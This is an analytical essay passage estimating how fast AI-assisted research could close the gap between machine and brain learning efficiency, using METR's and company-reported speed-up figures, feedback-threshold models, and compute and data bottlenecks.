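### The conversion with a changing rate

Let T₀ be the number of years the gap would take to close at the old rate. If AI makes algorithmic research m times as fast, and m stays fixed, each calendar year brings m years' worth of progress:

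T = T₀/m

If research goes twice as fast, the 8.4 years for a 10,000x gap at 3x a year become 4.2.

Research speed might also keep growing. If it starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, it reaches e^(gt) after t years. Adding up the progress until year T, measured in years at the old rate, gives

(e^(gT) − 1)/g = T₀

and therefore

T = ln(1 + gT₀)/g

If research speed doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.693, and the estimate falls from 8.4 years to about 2.8. The table shows the number of years for several gaps. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has observed research speed doubling year after year.

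| Gap and old rate | Constant rate | Twice as fast throughout | Speed doubles every two years | Speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x at 3x a year | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 500x at 3x a year | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000x at 3x a year | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 500x at 1.3x a year | 23.7 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 10,000x at 1.3x a year | 35.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 4.7 |

A fixed speed-up in research shortens every wait by the same proportion, but a growing one shortens longer waits by a larger proportion. If research speed stays constant, closing a 10,000x gap takes 27 years longer under an estimate of 1.3x progress a year than under one of 3x. If research speed doubles every year, the difference is less than two years.

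### How much faster research has become

The most direct estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, compute data and the test results of unreleased models. They found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. To allow for other uncertainties, they widened the range to 1.3–3. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and concluded that faster growth in compute didn't explain it.

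The 1.9x comes from Anthropic's own index of test results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful before publishing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster. In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

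The 1.9x is a speed-up in capability, which also depends on compute, so it isn't a value for m. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, physical compute kept growing 5x a year, and algorithms had been improving 3x a year before the speed-up. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before. With m at 3, the 500x gap would close in 1.9 years instead of 5.7. But like the earlier estimates, this calculation counts gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. It also counts gains from more practice on checkable tasks, so the speed-up in learning efficiency itself may be much smaller.

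Anthropic's statements were more cautious before METR's study. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, where "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

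The share of the work Claude does is also a poor measure of how much faster research gets. If Claude finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

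Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's September report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures are self-reported. They show that OpenAI finds the agents worth paying for, but they measure what goes into the research, not how much sooner it leads to discoveries.

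Technical workers' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they put the gain at 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4x in the spring of 2026, and in informal polls in October some of them said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that the company has shown only faster coding under human control, whereas human-level AI will require new ideas. If closing the efficiency gap also requires new ideas, faster coding helps only as far as it lets researchers test more of them.

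### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research could speed up for a while and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Their condition is

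(g_A/g_R) × ε × 6.5 > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort (including staff, experiments and AI labour), and ε is the proportional increase in research effort when the models gain one ECI point. The models gain 6.5 ECI points when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is 1. Acceleration then sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers roughly no benefit. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold.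 Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

This conclusion, like the conversion into years, depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10x a year, Ho's best guess, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If they improve 1.3x a year, the threshold rises above 60%. The gain per point may also be increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note about the paper, METR (2026) calls these numbers very loose and says its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

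The threshold also affects which columns of the table are realistic. In this model, if the feedback stays at a constant strength below the threshold, steady growth in staff and chips leads to a steady rate of progress. Research speed can keep doubling only if the feedback reaches the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares feedback with the growing difficulty of research. It finds that a system can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid even if the system hasn't passed it. METR's 1.9x therefore doesn't show whether the feedback has reached the threshold.

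The feedback is stronger if AI also earns money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a simple simulation. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result shows only that the feedback overcomes diminishing returns under those assumptions.

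### What could hold the speed-up down

AI systems doing research would still need chips for experiments. Forethought roughly calculates the speedup at the point when an AI company could make as much progress with its AI systems alone as with its human researchers alone. Because AI systems and humans have different strengths, together they might do ten times as much thinking as the humans alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and compute for the other half, software progress speeds up by 10^0.5, or about 3x. If thinking accounts for only 30%, it speeds up by about 2x.

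Nobody knows the right share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. They also cite an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how easily researchers' work can replace experimental compute. Under the model that ties algorithmic progress to compute growth, progress could be much slower if chips run short.

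New ideas also tend to become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research. AI systems might make the easy improvements quickly and then need much more research for each further gain.

AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. If two processes each account for half the compute and AI makes only one of them 1,000 times as efficient, the total falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is rapid until the other process accounts for most of the compute. They expect AI to help less with new network designs and most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, which would not narrow the efficiency gap.

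### The brain as a waypoint

Algorithms will eventually stop improving, but the limit may be well beyond the brain. In its research note on physical limits, Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. Matching the brain would account for about five of these, and the other seven are the middle of its estimate for gains beyond that. Algorithms could surpass the brain because people spend little of their lives in focused study, and because evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search, under biological constraints that machines don't have.

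If efficiency improved at a constant 3x a year, machines would take 10.5 years to gain the five orders of magnitude needed to match the brain, and nearly 15 more to gain the other seven. If research speed doubled every year, those periods would shrink to about three years and little more than one. On these assumptions, progress would continue quickly past human-level efficiency.

Forethought's limit of 12 orders of magnitude is speculative. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023 is only slightly more than four orders of magnitude. But the limit would delay machines from reaching the brain's level only if it were far lower than Forethought thinks.

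### Whether data would run out

Even if software can improve that far, AI systems might lack the data to get there. Forethought argues in a separate article that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Better software needs less data, so the acceleration doesn't require ever more of it. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

Forethought expects two delays. First, developers now improve training data largely by drawing on human experts, and AI systems that surpass those experts will have to create better examples themselves. Second, there is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. A technique an AI system has just invented has no such literature, so the next models will understand it less well.

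Forethought treats both as delays that lengthen every later step by about the same proportion. Two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the two delays together more than doubled the length of the whole process.

This argument fails if each new technique is harder for AI to learn than the last. That could happen if each one is further from anything people have written about and learning methods don't improve fast enough to compensate. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of compute could block the acceleration. If algorithms improve only half as fast when training compute stays constant, the feedback is half as strong.

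### Whether an inefficient learner can discover an efficient one

Forethought argues that automated researchers would overcome the shortage of data about real jobs by discovering a far more data-efficient way to learn. AI systems could then learn a job from about as many examples as a person needs. Patel says this is also the AI companies' plan. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he asks, but doesn't settle, whether systems that learn much less efficiently than people can solve the research problems that stand between them and human-like learning.

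A learning method often works far beyond the tasks it was developed on. AlphaZero's method works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. AI systems could therefore develop a method on programming and mathematics problems, where tests are cheap, and then apply it elsewhere. Running many tests could make up for learning little from each one.

Evolution also shows that an inefficient search can find an efficient learner, given enough computation. Cotra's median estimate of the computation done during evolution is about 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute. AI researchers would search far more intelligently than evolution did, but nobody knows by how much.

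A commenter on Forethought's article suspects that AI has to become data-efficient before research can keep accelerating without more compute. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and because the frontier keeps moving, they have to develop it from few examples. AI systems that need thousands of examples might always be behind. If so, sustained acceleration would come only after machines had roughly matched people's data efficiency, too late to help close that gap.

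Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that research agents will make rapid progress on benchmarks while remaining weak at breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also think a system trying only to improve its benchmark scores might discover such a method anyway. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more doubtful that automated AI research would soon lead to general ability, because he thinks general ability takes slow practice in the real world.

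The right value of m therefore depends on what kind of progress would close the gap. If many easily tested improvements would be enough, m could be about 3 and might grow. If closing the gap takes a discovery of the kind Byrnes expects, m for that discovery could stay close to 1 even if AI doubled or tripled the pace of ordinary progress.
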